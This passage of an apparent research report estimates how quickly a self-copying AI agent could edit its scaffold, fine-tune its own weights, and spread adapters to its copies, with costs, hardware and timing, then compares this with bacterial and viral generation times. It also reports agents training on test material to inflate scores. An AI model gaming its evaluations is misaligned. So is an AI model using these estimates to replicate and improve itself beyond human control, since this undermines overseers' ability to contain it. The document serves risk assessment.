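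Watching more copies for less time could mislead the agent, because the risk of shutdown is unlikely to be the same every day. If it were, watching about 2,900 copies of each version for three days would give roughly the same statistical power as watching fewer copies for longer. But if most shutdowns come after the median detection time of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite, a three-day test would miss nearly all of them and could favour a version that does well at first and then fails.

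An edit can also change how well an agent makes later edits, which becomes visible only in its descendants. Wang and colleagues compared each agent's score with the best result among its descendants on SWE-bench Verified. The scores that DGM uses to choose parents had a correlation of 0.285 with those best results, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation. HGM's estimate, which is based partly on the descendants' test results, had a correlation of 0.778, but it isn't available until the descendants exist and have taken some tests.

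Coding agents have an advantage here because editing their own scaffold is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that when DGM works on tasks other than coding, an agent's success at the task no longer reliably reflects its ability to produce better agents. The number of working copies an agent leaves would be even further removed from task success, and none of these systems measured it.

### When testing is not the slow part

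Large improvements take fewer trials to detect, but testing them still takes longer than writing them unless each trial is short. In Anthropic's test of inherited notes, success rose from 45% to 84%, a difference that 20 trials of each version would usually detect. At 54 minutes a trial, 20 trials take 18 hours on one machine. The clearest exceptions are simple repairs. If an agent always crashes at the same line of code, one successful run after the edit is nearly enough to test it.

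Tasks with instant automatic checks are a stronger exception. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model alters programs and an automatic evaluator scores each result. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the evaluator compiles each program, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool. If a check takes one second, 740 checks take about 12 minutes. If the check gives the same result every time, one run is enough, and writing the program may well take longer than scoring it.

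However, somebody has to write the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also works on programs for a given problem, not on its own scaffold. A self-copying agent could quickly check whether a file arrived intact or a model replies, but there is no instant check for finding a machine and staying on it.

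The third exception is an agent that adopts its edits with little or no testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task. ELITE changes its scaffold between tasks. In each generation, it writes seven different improvements to the same parent, reads the resulting programs, and combines the compatible ones into a single new agent. It then checks only that the new agent starts and that its tools and main loop run. Ten generations took 4.9 hours, or about half an hour each.

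In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, ELITE adopted a new agent in five of the ten generations. The score rose from 60% to 86.7%, with two drops along the way. Untested edits therefore improved the agent quickly overall, although some made it worse.

When Ren and colleagues stopped checking that the program runs, the final agents averaged 52% over three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with the check, one of the first seven new agents solved only 3.3% of its tasks, while the other six solved between 76.7% and 83.3%. ELITE did not adopt any of the seven whole, so the bad one did little harm.

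An agent working alone on its own machine would be at greater risk, because if it adopted such an edit in place, it might then be unable to undo it. Keeping a second agent on the old scaffold would protect the lineage, much as the locked copies do in Harris's model.

Testing is most likely to take longer than writing when an edit makes a small improvement to a task that is slow and succeeds only some of the time. Copying to a new machine is that kind of task, so most edits meant to improve copying would take far longer to test than to write. An agent that skips the test will accept some harmful edits.

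### A range for the editing cycle

Most published systems finish a round in less than a day. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) reports 40 to 60 minutes for each round of changes to the guidance and skills of coding agents. DGM took about 8.4 hours per round in 2025. Both had research budgets and ready-made tasks.

| | Editing cycle | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 30 minutes | A fast model writes several edits and combines them, and the agent checks only that the result runs |
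| Central | 8 hours | The agent tries the edit on several dozen short tasks, some of them at the same time, and can reliably detect only large improvements |
| High | 30 days | The agent measures survival over a month, or runs 740 copying trials one after another on a single machine |

An agent could edit its prompt and adopt the change in under a minute if it skipped testing, but testing is part of the cycle. The central value is based on coding benchmarks, and testing the agent's ability to copy itself would take longer. Fifty trials at 54 minutes each take 45 hours on one machine.

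The range is also for a single cycle, whether or not the agent keeps the edit. If the agent keeps one edit in ten and tests them one at a time, with eight-hour cycles it adopts an edit about every three days, which happens to match the central estimate for the copying interval. An agent that tested ten edits at once could adopt one about every eight hours, at the same cost per adopted edit.

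## How long an agent needs to fine-tune its own weights

To change its weights, and not just its prompt or scaffold, an agent has to train its model further, which requires a GPU with plenty of memory, suitable data and a training program. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on a modest amount of data takes about two to four hours on one rented GPU. Gathering the data, fixing failed runs and testing the result usually take longer.

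### What each kind of training changes

A model's weights are mostly large grids of numbers, or matrices. In ordinary fine-tuning, a program feeds the model example texts, compares its prediction for each token with the token that comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each matrix W, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + B × A in place of W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000, so the adapter needs only 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. A higher rank allows a more complicated change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, explains that so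 few numbers can be enough because fine-tuning data contain far less information than the weights can hold.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can adjust the whole model or just an adapter.

An agent could write many lessons in its notes instead of training on them. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) compared the two methods by giving agents the same summary either as a note in the prompt or through a small adapter, which takes up no space there. In episodes of more than 30 steps, newer observations crowded out the note, and the agents given the note got stuck in the same ways as before.

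### Computing time and memory

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

Suppose an agent trains a model of 27 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, for example 20,000 texts of 500 tokens each. This takes 1.6 × 10^18 operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and at 40% of that speed the training takes about 3.6 hours. An A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the training costs roughly $4 to $7.

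Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and only that part counts in the formula. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, all of which have to fit in memory, but it uses only about 3 billion for each token, so the same data would take 24 minutes at the same efficiency.

Memory is often a harder limit than time. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model take 54 GB, and the larger version of the A100 has 80 GB. Full training with a standard optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each number, needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

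- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

That comes to about 430 GB, which requires six A100s, not counting the memory for the text being processed. An agent would probably rent a machine with eight. The eight would finish the arithmetic in about 27 minutes at the same total cost, if they lost no time exchanging data.

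Training an adapter avoids most of this memory use because the original weights need no gradients or running averages. If the adapter has 0.64% as many parameters as the model, about 170 million, training it adds less than 3 GB to the 54 GB of weights. Both fit on one 80 GB A100, with over 20 GB left for the text being processed. The program can also skip about two of the six operations per parameter. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, puts the computing at about 67% of full fine-tuning. This cuts the time from 3.6 hours to 2.4.

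Measured times are of the same order as the formula's estimates but don't match them closely. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 108 adapter runs, each on a single 40 GB A100. The runs averaged 3.1 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.8 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. By the formula, the larger model should have taken more than twice as long, so the runs presumably spent much of their time on something other than arithmetic. At Amazon's prices, each adapter cost about $9 when eight ran in parallel.

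### Sending an adapter to existing copies

At two bytes per parameter, the 170-million-parameter adapter is a file of about 350 MB. Sending it over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes 28 seconds, compared with 72 minutes for the full weights. One agent could send it to 1,000 existing copies, one after another, in about eight hours. Sending each of them new full weights would take 50 days.

The adapter contains only adjustments to the sender's original weights, so the copies need those same weights to use it. They can remove the adapter if it makes them worse. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), agents switched between adapters during a task, much as they would pick a tool. Each adapter was trained on 20,000 examples.

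Whether adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning depends on the settings and the data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) compared the two on programming and mathematics, and found that adapters learned less but preserved more of what the model could already do. Thinking Machines later found that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), full fine-tuning scored about 0.04 higher than adapters on a scale from 0 to 1, for models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. But the full fine-tuning also used a larger dataset, which may account for the difference.

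### Why reinforcement learning takes longer

A training text provides a correction at every token, while an attempt graded only as pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. Reinforcement learning therefore needs many attempts, and the model has to generate all of them.

Suppose an agent trains an adapter for its 27-billion-parameter model over 50 rounds. In each round it tries 32 tasks eight times each, and each attempt uses 4,000 tokens, for a total of 12,800 attempts and about 51 million tokens. If one A100 works on many attempts at once and produces 1,000 tokens a second in total, generating the tokens takes about 14 hours. Training on them takes another 12 hours, so the run lasts a little over a day and costs about $27 to $53.

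These attempts involve only writing text. If each attempt were a real copy to another machine and took 54 minutes, as in Palisade's chain, 12,800 attempts run one at a time would take 480 days. With 256 machines, the model could make 256 attempts at once, but it would have to finish each round before learning from it, so the 50 rounds would take at least 45 hours.

Researchers who use fast hardware still allow many hours for fine-tuning. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave a model of only 1 billion parameters five hours of reinforcement learning on 43,000 mathematics, coding and science prompts. They allowed 12 hours for a larger coding model on four GB300s, which are much faster than A100s.

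### From computing time to a whole cycle

Before the fine-tuning cycle can start, the agent has to choose a skill to improve, such as installing software on unfamiliar machines. It then has to gather data.

A public dataset takes little time to fetch, since 10 million tokens of text are only about 40 MB. If the agent writes the examples itself at 50 tokens a second, it needs 56 hours, more than 15 times as long as the training. Writing many examples at once, at a combined 1,000 tokens a second, would reduce this to just under three hours.

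Records of real successes can take much longer to collect. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained another model on 227 records of software work. The trained model's score on a development test rose from 34% to 60%. At an average of 2.7 hours per success, an agent would need almost 26 days on one machine to collect 227 successful copies to learn from.

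Training runs also fail. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 ten hours on one H100 to make a small model, Gemma-3-4B, better at writing Python functions. Opus began with 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after 5 hours 43 minutes with 38% of the work done. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed a run, tracked down a missing settings file, and trained once more on 30,000. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole job cost $4.62 in API fees and took 9 hours 20 minutes, over 60% of which went on the run that timed out.

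Some mistakes show up only in the finished model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 training sessions run by leading models. In 23 of them, the new model failed to end its replies properly because the agent had mishandled the end-of-reply marker. More detailed instructions reduced this to 14 in another 100 sessions. An agent that started using weights with this fault without testing them might be unable to finish a single command.

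Even if the new weights work, training on one task can damage other abilities. By the formula used earlier for scaffolds, detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90% takes about 430 trials of each version. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) counted an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per session over 1,338 sessions. These evaluations measured the skill that the agents were trying to improve, so they could easily miss damage to other abilities.

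Agents also sometimes invalidate the test. An automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for training on test material, or close imitations of it, 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. If a self-copying agent trained on its own tests, nobody would correct the score, and the agent might adopt weights that were no better than its old ones.

### How well agents train other models

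RE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, gave agents open-ended research tasks and compared their performance with that of human experts. PostTrainBench is closer to what a self-copying agent would have to do. An agent gets a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions. The agent has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on one test, and must write the training program and find the data itself. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests.

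The best agent in March 2026, built on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% for a group of specialised agents that all ran GLM-5.2.

| Who trained the model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2, in the Claude Code scaffold | 31.7% |
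| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2, in TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The models' developers | 51.1% |

The benchmark's creators revised it in July to make cheating harder, so the older and newer scores are not strictly comparable. Agents previously closed 36% of the gap between the base models' score of 7.5% and the developers' score, and they now close 72%.

Agents have outperformed a model's developers at training it in single skills. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to make correct function calls 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, the agent was preparing the model for only one test, while Google was training a general assistant. Developers also use far more computing power, often thousands of GPU-hours.

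Zhou and colleagues compared agents with human engineering more evenly by giving both sides the same hardware and 12 hours to train a coding model by reinforcement learning. The human side used Miles, an existing training system with a published recipe, and its model solved 53.9% of the test tasks. The agents had to build most of their own system within the 12 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 53.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 53.0% and Claude Opus 5 51.7%, and their differences from the human result could all be due to chance. The best agent with open weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 44.2%. The three highest-scoring agents could not train themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their weights.

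Gao and colleagues counted 522 rounds of training by GPT-5.5 over 28 sessions of up to ten hours each, an average of at most 32 minutes per round. About one round in five brought an improvement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran 202 rounds, which took at most 83 minutes on average, and almost half of them brought an improvement. Both agents therefore needed less than three hours per improvement on average. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about seven times as much computing per token as one with 4 billion, so its rounds would take longer on the same GPU.

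### When the model trains itself

Results on small base models probably overstate how much an agent could improve its own model. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach a score of about 30% just by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. A model that can run an agent has normally learned these skills already, so it has fewer easy gains left.

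*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model produces its own training data and settings, together called a self-edit. On tasks it had not seen in training, a model with 1 billion parameters got no answers right without self-edits. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time at first, and 72.5% of the time after it had learned which kinds worked. That learning took a lot of computation, because the researchers sampled 15 self-edits for every training task and had to train and test a separate model on each. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold, but that SEAL restricts it to data and settings.

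Meng and colleagues tested a case closer to that of a self-copying agent. They gave Qwen3.8-27B $500 to spend on training and testing services and asked it to improve itself. Qwen trained one version of itself on 472 examples and another on 856. On six tasks, the original model scored 0.58, the 472-example version 0.75 and the 856-example version 0.58. Qwen chose the 472-example version, which scored 0.563 on the full set of 37 tasks, slightly below the original model's 0.567.

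The agent completed every step of the cycle, but the resulting model was no better. Six tasks were too few to base a choice on. This was a single run on one benchmark, so it doesn't rule out that such a model can improve itself.

Agents that have already improved their scaffolds may also gain less from training. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, an adapter raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 0.131 with the original scaffold but by only 0.007 with an improved one. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.126 with the original scaffold and 0.082 with the improved one, so the benefits of the adapter and the better scaffold mostly added together.

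### Agents that cannot train their own weights

An agent that uses its model through an API can't change the weights unless the provider sells a training service for that model. It could train an open model and switch to it, but that model might be less capable.

A copy on weak hardware may have enough memory to run its model but not to fine-tune it. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB of memory and can run on a good gaming GPU. Ordinary adapter training uses the 16-bit weights and needs at least 57 GB. A variant of LoRA trains the adapter on top of the compressed weights, which lets some machines that could otherwise only run the model fine-tune it too. Kimi K2.5 used this variant in over half of its PostTrainBench scripts.

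It would not help Anthropic's linked TV boxes much. At 0.39 tokens a second, going through 10 million tokens once would take about 300 days. Models process text faster than they generate it, but training also requires computing adjustments to the weights.

Very large models need too much memory for an agent to fine-tune them. Training all 744 billion parameters of GLM-5.2 would require nearly 12,000 GB, or about 150 A100s. Even training an adapter would require at least 19 A100s to hold the model's 16-bit weights.

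An agent with money but no suitable GPU can pay for a training service. The agents in Meng and colleagues' experiment worked on machines without GPUs and sent their data to Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that trains adapters for open models. A copy that can't train at all could still receive an adapter from one that can.

### Is skill or compute the limit?

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* concludes that agents reliably carry out the training they plan and that the main limit is something else. If so, a lineage might benefit more from better judgement than from more GPUs.

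The best evidence on how long an agent needs to fine-tune its own weights comes from experiments that changed the agent's skill but kept its GPU time the same. *TrainExplorer* found that agents tend to stay with the first training method they try and often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. Its system lists methods from over 300 research papers and changes one component at a time. This raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7% to 39.0% within the same ten hours.

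Gao and colleagues trained the agent's own model to be better at training other models. After this, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed a training run in all 28 settings, up from 15, and produced a better model in 26, up from 11. Its average score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. The number of improved models Qwen3.5-9B produced rose from one to 15. They did not have either model train its own successor.

Extra time, money or training often brought little or no improvement. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues offered agents 20 hours, many stopped before ten. Meng and colleagues doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000 in four cases. Three scores rose, two of them only slightly, and one fell. None of the agents spent all of the money. In eight of ten comparisons on small tests, the version with more training did worse than the one with less or none.

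However, most of these experiments used small models or provided training as a service, so the agents rarely had to make sure a model would fit in memory. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Acquiring skill can also take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues kept 324 training sessions by stronger models, each up to five hours long, for their agents to learn from. Those sessions total up to about 1,600 hours, not counting the ones they discarded.

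The claim is therefore convincing for small adapters, where another run costs a few dollars and the hard part is knowing what to train on and whether the training worked. It is weaker for full fine-tuning, because many agents would not have enough memory. It is weakest for reinforcement learning on slow tasks, where even an expert would have to wait for thousands of attempts.

### Ranges for the fine-tuning cycle

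These estimates are for a model with 27 billion parameters, though the low values also allow for smaller or faster models. Like the estimates for edits, each covers one cycle, whether or not the result is kept.

| Kind of training | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small adapter | 1 hour | 12 hours | 4 weeks |
| Full fine-tune | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 hours | 3 days | 7 weeks |

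The low values assume that data or practice tasks are ready, the first run works, and a short test is enough. An hour is realistic for training an adapter on a small model. In one session described in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Claude Code trained four successive versions within four hours and raised the score on a school mathematics test from 10% to 65%. The 12-hour figure for reinforcement learning comes from Zhou and colleagues' test on four GB300s.

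In the central adapter estimate, the agent spends three hours writing data, five hours on two training runs because the first fails, and four hours on tests. On one A100 this costs $12 to $24. Meng and colleagues' experiment gives the estimate some support. Whole sessions in that experiment, including scaffold changes and the final test, averaged 3 to 9 hours depending on the agent, though a ready-made training service saved those agents time.

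The central estimate for a full fine-tune assumes 100 million tokens and eight A100s. Two runs take nine hours, and preparation and testing take the rest of the day, for a total cost of $190 to $380. The central estimate for reinforcement learning assumes one A100. It includes a run of just over a day, a failed run of the same length, and about 20 hours to build the scoring program and test the result, for a total cost of $72 to $144.

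The high values assume that the agent learns from real copying. Collecting 227 successes on one machine takes up nearly all of the four weeks. Making 12,800 attempts on ten machines takes about seven weeks.

An agent with $0.50 an hour to spare would need to save for 36 hours to pay for the central adapter cycle on a second A100 at $1.50 an hour. It would need to save twice as long for a new copy.

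## Generation times of bacteria and viruses in the laboratory and in hosts

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in laboratory cultures with plenty of oxygen and food, three times as fast as an agent that takes an hour to copy itself. No culture can keep up that pace for long. After a day, 72 doublings would have turned one cell into several thousand tonnes of bacteria. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, estimate that *E. coli* divides about once every 15 hours in the wild. They point out that the gut has no oxygen and that *E. coli* probably spends much of its time there close to starvation.

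Other species have very different generation times in the laboratory. The marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can divide in under ten minutes, while *Syntrophobacter fumaroxidans* takes 140 hours, perhaps because nobody has found the conditions that suit it.

### Inferring generations from mutations

It is nearly impossible to watch bacteria divide inside an animal, so Gibson and colleagues worked out the doubling time from two mutation rates. The first is the number of mutations that a species accumulates per year in the wild, which researchers measure by comparing the genomes of samples from different years. The second is the number per generation, which they measure in the laboratory by growing bacteria for a known number of generations and then sequencing them. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

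doubling time in hours = 8,760 × mutations per generation ÷ mutations per year

*E. coli* accumulates 1.44 × 10^−7 mutations per site in its genome per year, and 2.54 × 10^−10 per site per generation. Dividing the yearly rate by the per-generation rate gives 567 generations a year, or one every 15 hours. Both rates were available for five species.

| Species | Main habitat | Laboratory | Wild (standard error) | Ratio |
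| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | Estuaries and the sea | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours (0.26) | 1.7 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | Skin and airways | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours (0.98) | 4.7 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | Soil, water and patients' lungs | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours (0.77) | 4.6 |
| *Escherichia coli* | Gut | 20 minutes | 15 hours (7.7) | 45 |
| *Salmonella enterica* | Gut, sometimes soil | 30 minutes | 25 hours (7.9) | 50 |

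The standard errors are large, and a rough 95% interval for *E. coli* runs from almost zero to about 30 hours. The study calls these figures doubling times, but they are generation times, because mutations build up along lines of descent whether or not the population grows.

Gibson and colleagues also estimated how doubling times in the wild vary across bacterial species, using yearly mutation rates from 34 species and per-generation mutation rates from 26. The estimated median was 7 hours (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 14.2 hours), compared with 3 hours for more than 200 species in the laboratory. If the two rates are moderately correlated across species, about 10% of species double in under an hour in the wild and about 4% take over 100 hours.

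The method assumes that bacteria mutate as often per generation in the wild as in the laboratory. They probably mutate more often in the wild, since stress raises mutation rates and some mutations arise even when a cell isn't dividing. If so, the true doubling times are longer than the estimates. In the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, mutations build up about as fast in latent infections as in active ones, so they may be a poor measure of how often it divides.

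The second assumption, that natural selection removes no mutations, causes an error in the other direction. Harmful mutations tend to disappear before sampling, which makes the yearly mutation rate look too low and the doubling time too long. Gibson and colleagues put this error at about 37%, although it could reach a factor of 2.7 if selection also acts strongly on mutations that leave proteins unchanged. Genes acquired from other bacteria can distort the result either way. Together, these errors are unlikely to explain a 45-fold gap between the laboratory and the gut.

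### Measuring division inside hosts

The mutation-based estimate of 2.3 hours for *P. aeruginosa* falls within the range of an independent estimate. Fast-growing cells contain more ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, and researchers used the ribosome content of bacteria from a cystic fibrosis patient to estimate a doubling time of 1.9 to 2.4 hours.

Researchers can count divisions more directly using plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. *A Microfluidic Chip for Studies of the Dynamics of Antibiotic Resistance Selection* describes a plasmid that replicates only when a certain chemical is present. Once researchers remove the chemical, dividing cells can only split their existing copies between their daughter cells. When no cell has more than one copy, the fraction of cells with a plasmid halves at each division, so a 64-fold drop means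 six divisions.

Tuberculosis researchers use a plasmid that does replicate but gets lost at a steady rate, *s*, as cells divide. *Persistent Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection in mice requires PerM for successful cell division* gives the formulas:

- division rate = rate at which the logarithm of the plasmid-carrying share falls ÷ *s*
- death rate = division rate − growth rate of the population
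- doubling time = ln(2) ÷ division rate

Suppose *s* is 0.19, the value measured for the normal strain, and the share of bacteria with the plasmid falls from 80% to 40% in 30 days while the total number of bacteria stays the same. The division rate is then 0.12 per day, so the bacteria divide about every 5.7 days, and they die at the same rate.

Bacteria can keep dividing while their numbers barely change, if they die almost as fast as they divide. In *Replication Rates of Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Human Macrophages*, the number of bacteria inside human immune cells was nearly constant during the second week of infection. Loss of the plasmid, which occurs as bacteria divide, showed that they were dividing every 38 hours, at a rate of 0.43 per day, and dying at 0.40 per day. Calculating the generation time from the net growth rate of 0.03 per day would have given 23 days. *Molecular and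 microbiological methods for the identification of nonreplicating Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes similar results in mice with long-standing infections, where bacteria kept losing the plasmid after their numbers had levelled off. Bacteria starved of oxygen or carbon in the laboratory did not lose it, which suggests that they had stopped dividing.

Plasmid counts are also subject to error. *A symbiotic physical niche in Drosophila melanogaster regulates stable association*, a study of bacteria in fruit fly guts, notes that bacteria may lose the plasmid at a different rate inside an animal than in the laboratory. If only a few bacteria survive at some stage, the share with the plasmid can also change sharply by chance.

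Sequencing can measure growth without first putting a plasmid into the bacteria. A bacterium copies its chromosome from a fixed starting point, so a dividing population contains more DNA from near that point than from the far end. Two research groups turned the ratio between these amounts into measures of growth, and both obtained a median of about 1.3 for bacteria in the human gut. But Gibson and colleagues show that the two scales don't match. On one group's scale, calibrated with *E. coli* in a controlled culture, 1.3 corresponds to a doubling time of about 2.5 hours. The other group measured 1.77 for *Klebsiella oxytoca* in a newborn baby, and counts in the baby's faeces gave that species a doubling time of 19.7 hours. On that scale, a typical gut species with a value of 1.3 should take even longer. Sequencing can probably show which of two populations is dividing faster, but it does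 not yet give reliable doubling times in hours.

### How a daily dilution sets the number of generations

On 24 February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of *E. coli* in flasks with a little glucose. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) explains that a member of the laboratory has since moved 1% of each culture into fresh liquid every day. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, then wait for the next transfer. They must multiply 100-fold to regain their previous number, which takes log₂(100) = 6.64 doublings. That makes one generation every 3.6 hours on average, and about 500 every 75 days.

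The fastest possible division time doesn't affect the number of generations per day in this calculation. Bacteria that doubled every 20 minutes would finish their 6.64 doublings in 2.2 hours and then stop dividing for almost 22, while bacteria that doubled every two hours would need 13.3 hours to complete the same number.

The number of generations a day depends on how much the culture is diluted. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* reports 1, 3, 6.6 and 10 generations a day for daily dilutions of 2-fold, 8-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The most extreme dilution restarts the culture from a single cell, as in one of the experiments in *Mutations in Global Regulators Lead to Metabolic Selection during Adaptation*. The researchers picked one colony of *E. coli* a day and spread it on a fresh plate of rich growth medium, which gave 29.4 generations a day,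 or one every 49 minutes. Bacteria grown in a liquid version of the same medium and diluted 100-fold went through only 6.6 generations a day.

More food can support a larger population without increasing the number of generations. One of Lenski's populations evolved the ability to eat citrate, which had always been in the liquid, and reached about four times its previous density. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, it still went through about 6.7 generations a day, because each daily transfer still removed 99% of the cells and the remaining 1% multiplied about 100-fold before the next transfer.

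Selection continues even though the population's average number of generations per day is fixed. A rare variant that divides 10% faster than the others completes about 7.3 doublings a day while the others complete 6.64, so its share of the population grows by nearly 60% a day. Once the variant has taken over, the flask still has 6.64 generations a day.

### From cell to cell and from person to person

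A virus reproduces only inside cells, and an infected person carries a population of it. The virus therefore has two generation times, one between infected cells and one between infected people. For HIV, the time between people is several hundred times longer than the time between cells.

In Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, the cell-to-cell time came from watching the virus disappear. Five patients took ritonavir, a drug that makes new virus particles unable to infect cells, and the researchers measured the virus in their blood 15 times in a week. Old particles could still infect cells for a while, so the level held steady for over a day before it fell. The shape of the fall depends on two rates: the rate *c* at which the body clears particles, and the rate *δ* at which infected cells are lost. The average times in the two stages add up to a generation:

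generation time = 1/*c* + 1/*δ*

"HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo" (Perelson et al., 1996) estimated the generation time of HIV-1 from the fall in virus levels in five patients' blood after they began taking the drug ritonavir. Virus particles lasted 0.3 days on average and infected cells 2.2 days. The generation time is the sum of these lifespans, 2.6 days when calculated from the unrounded figures, or about 140 generations a year. The delay before virus levels fell gave an estimate of 1.2 days for the shortest possible replication cycle.

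This calculation assumed that ritonavir blocked all new infections. If some continued, virus levels would have fallen more slowly and infected cells would have seemed to live longer than they did. Markowitz, Louie and colleagues (2003), in *A Novel Antiviral Intervention Results in More Accurate Assessment*, repeated the measurement with a stronger combination of drugs and lowered the estimated generation time to about two days. According to *Half-life of virus-producing CD4+ T cell and generation time of HIV-1*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, the loss rate of infected cells in nine patients ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 per day and averaged 1.0, about twice the earlier figure.

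Estimates based on the virus's genes are somewhat shorter. *Taking Multiple Infections of Cells and Recombination into Account* fitted simulations to the genetic changes in nine patients over several years and obtained an average generation time of 1.1 to 1.2 days. *24 Hours in the Life of HIV-1 in a T Cell Line* (Mohammadi, Desfarges and colleagues, 2013) reports that HIV finishes its cycle in about 24 hours in a laboratory line of immune cells. Generation times in the laboratory and in patients therefore differ by at most about a factor of two, far less than for *E. coli*.

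HIV's generation time from person to person is much longer because people with untreated HIV can live and infect others for years. *Correcting the Actual Reproduction Number* (Nishiura, 2010) divides an infection into three stages. Each stage's share of onward infections is proportional to its length multiplied by its transmission rate.

| Stage | Length | Share of onward infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
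| Just after infection | 3 months | 31% |
| Without symptoms | 8.4 years | 42% |
| Late infection | 9 months | 27% |

The cohort generation time, averaged over all three stages, is about four years, or roughly 700 cell-to-cell generations of two days each. The mean age of parents, here the age of an infection when it is passed on, is much lower in a fast-growing epidemic. Nishiura estimates that new infections in France grew at a rate of 1.15 per year in the early epidemic. With that rate and the same three stages, the mean age is less than three months, so the choice of definition alone changes the generation time by a factor of about 20.

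Influenza and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, move between people much faster. *Estimating the generation time for influenza transmission using household data* (Chan, Morris and colleagues, 2025) followed 820 people in 246 American households, who recorded their symptoms and took a nasal swab every day for ten days. Because nobody sees the moment of infection, the study used a statistical model that weighted many possible infection times by how well they fitted the swabs and symptoms. The estimated average time between a person's infection and that of someone they infected was 3.2 days, with a 95% credible interval of 2.9 to 3.6.

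Within the households, the average generation time was only 2.8 days, because a household soon runs out of people to infect and this prevents later infections. The 3.2 days is an estimate of the average if there were always somebody left to infect.

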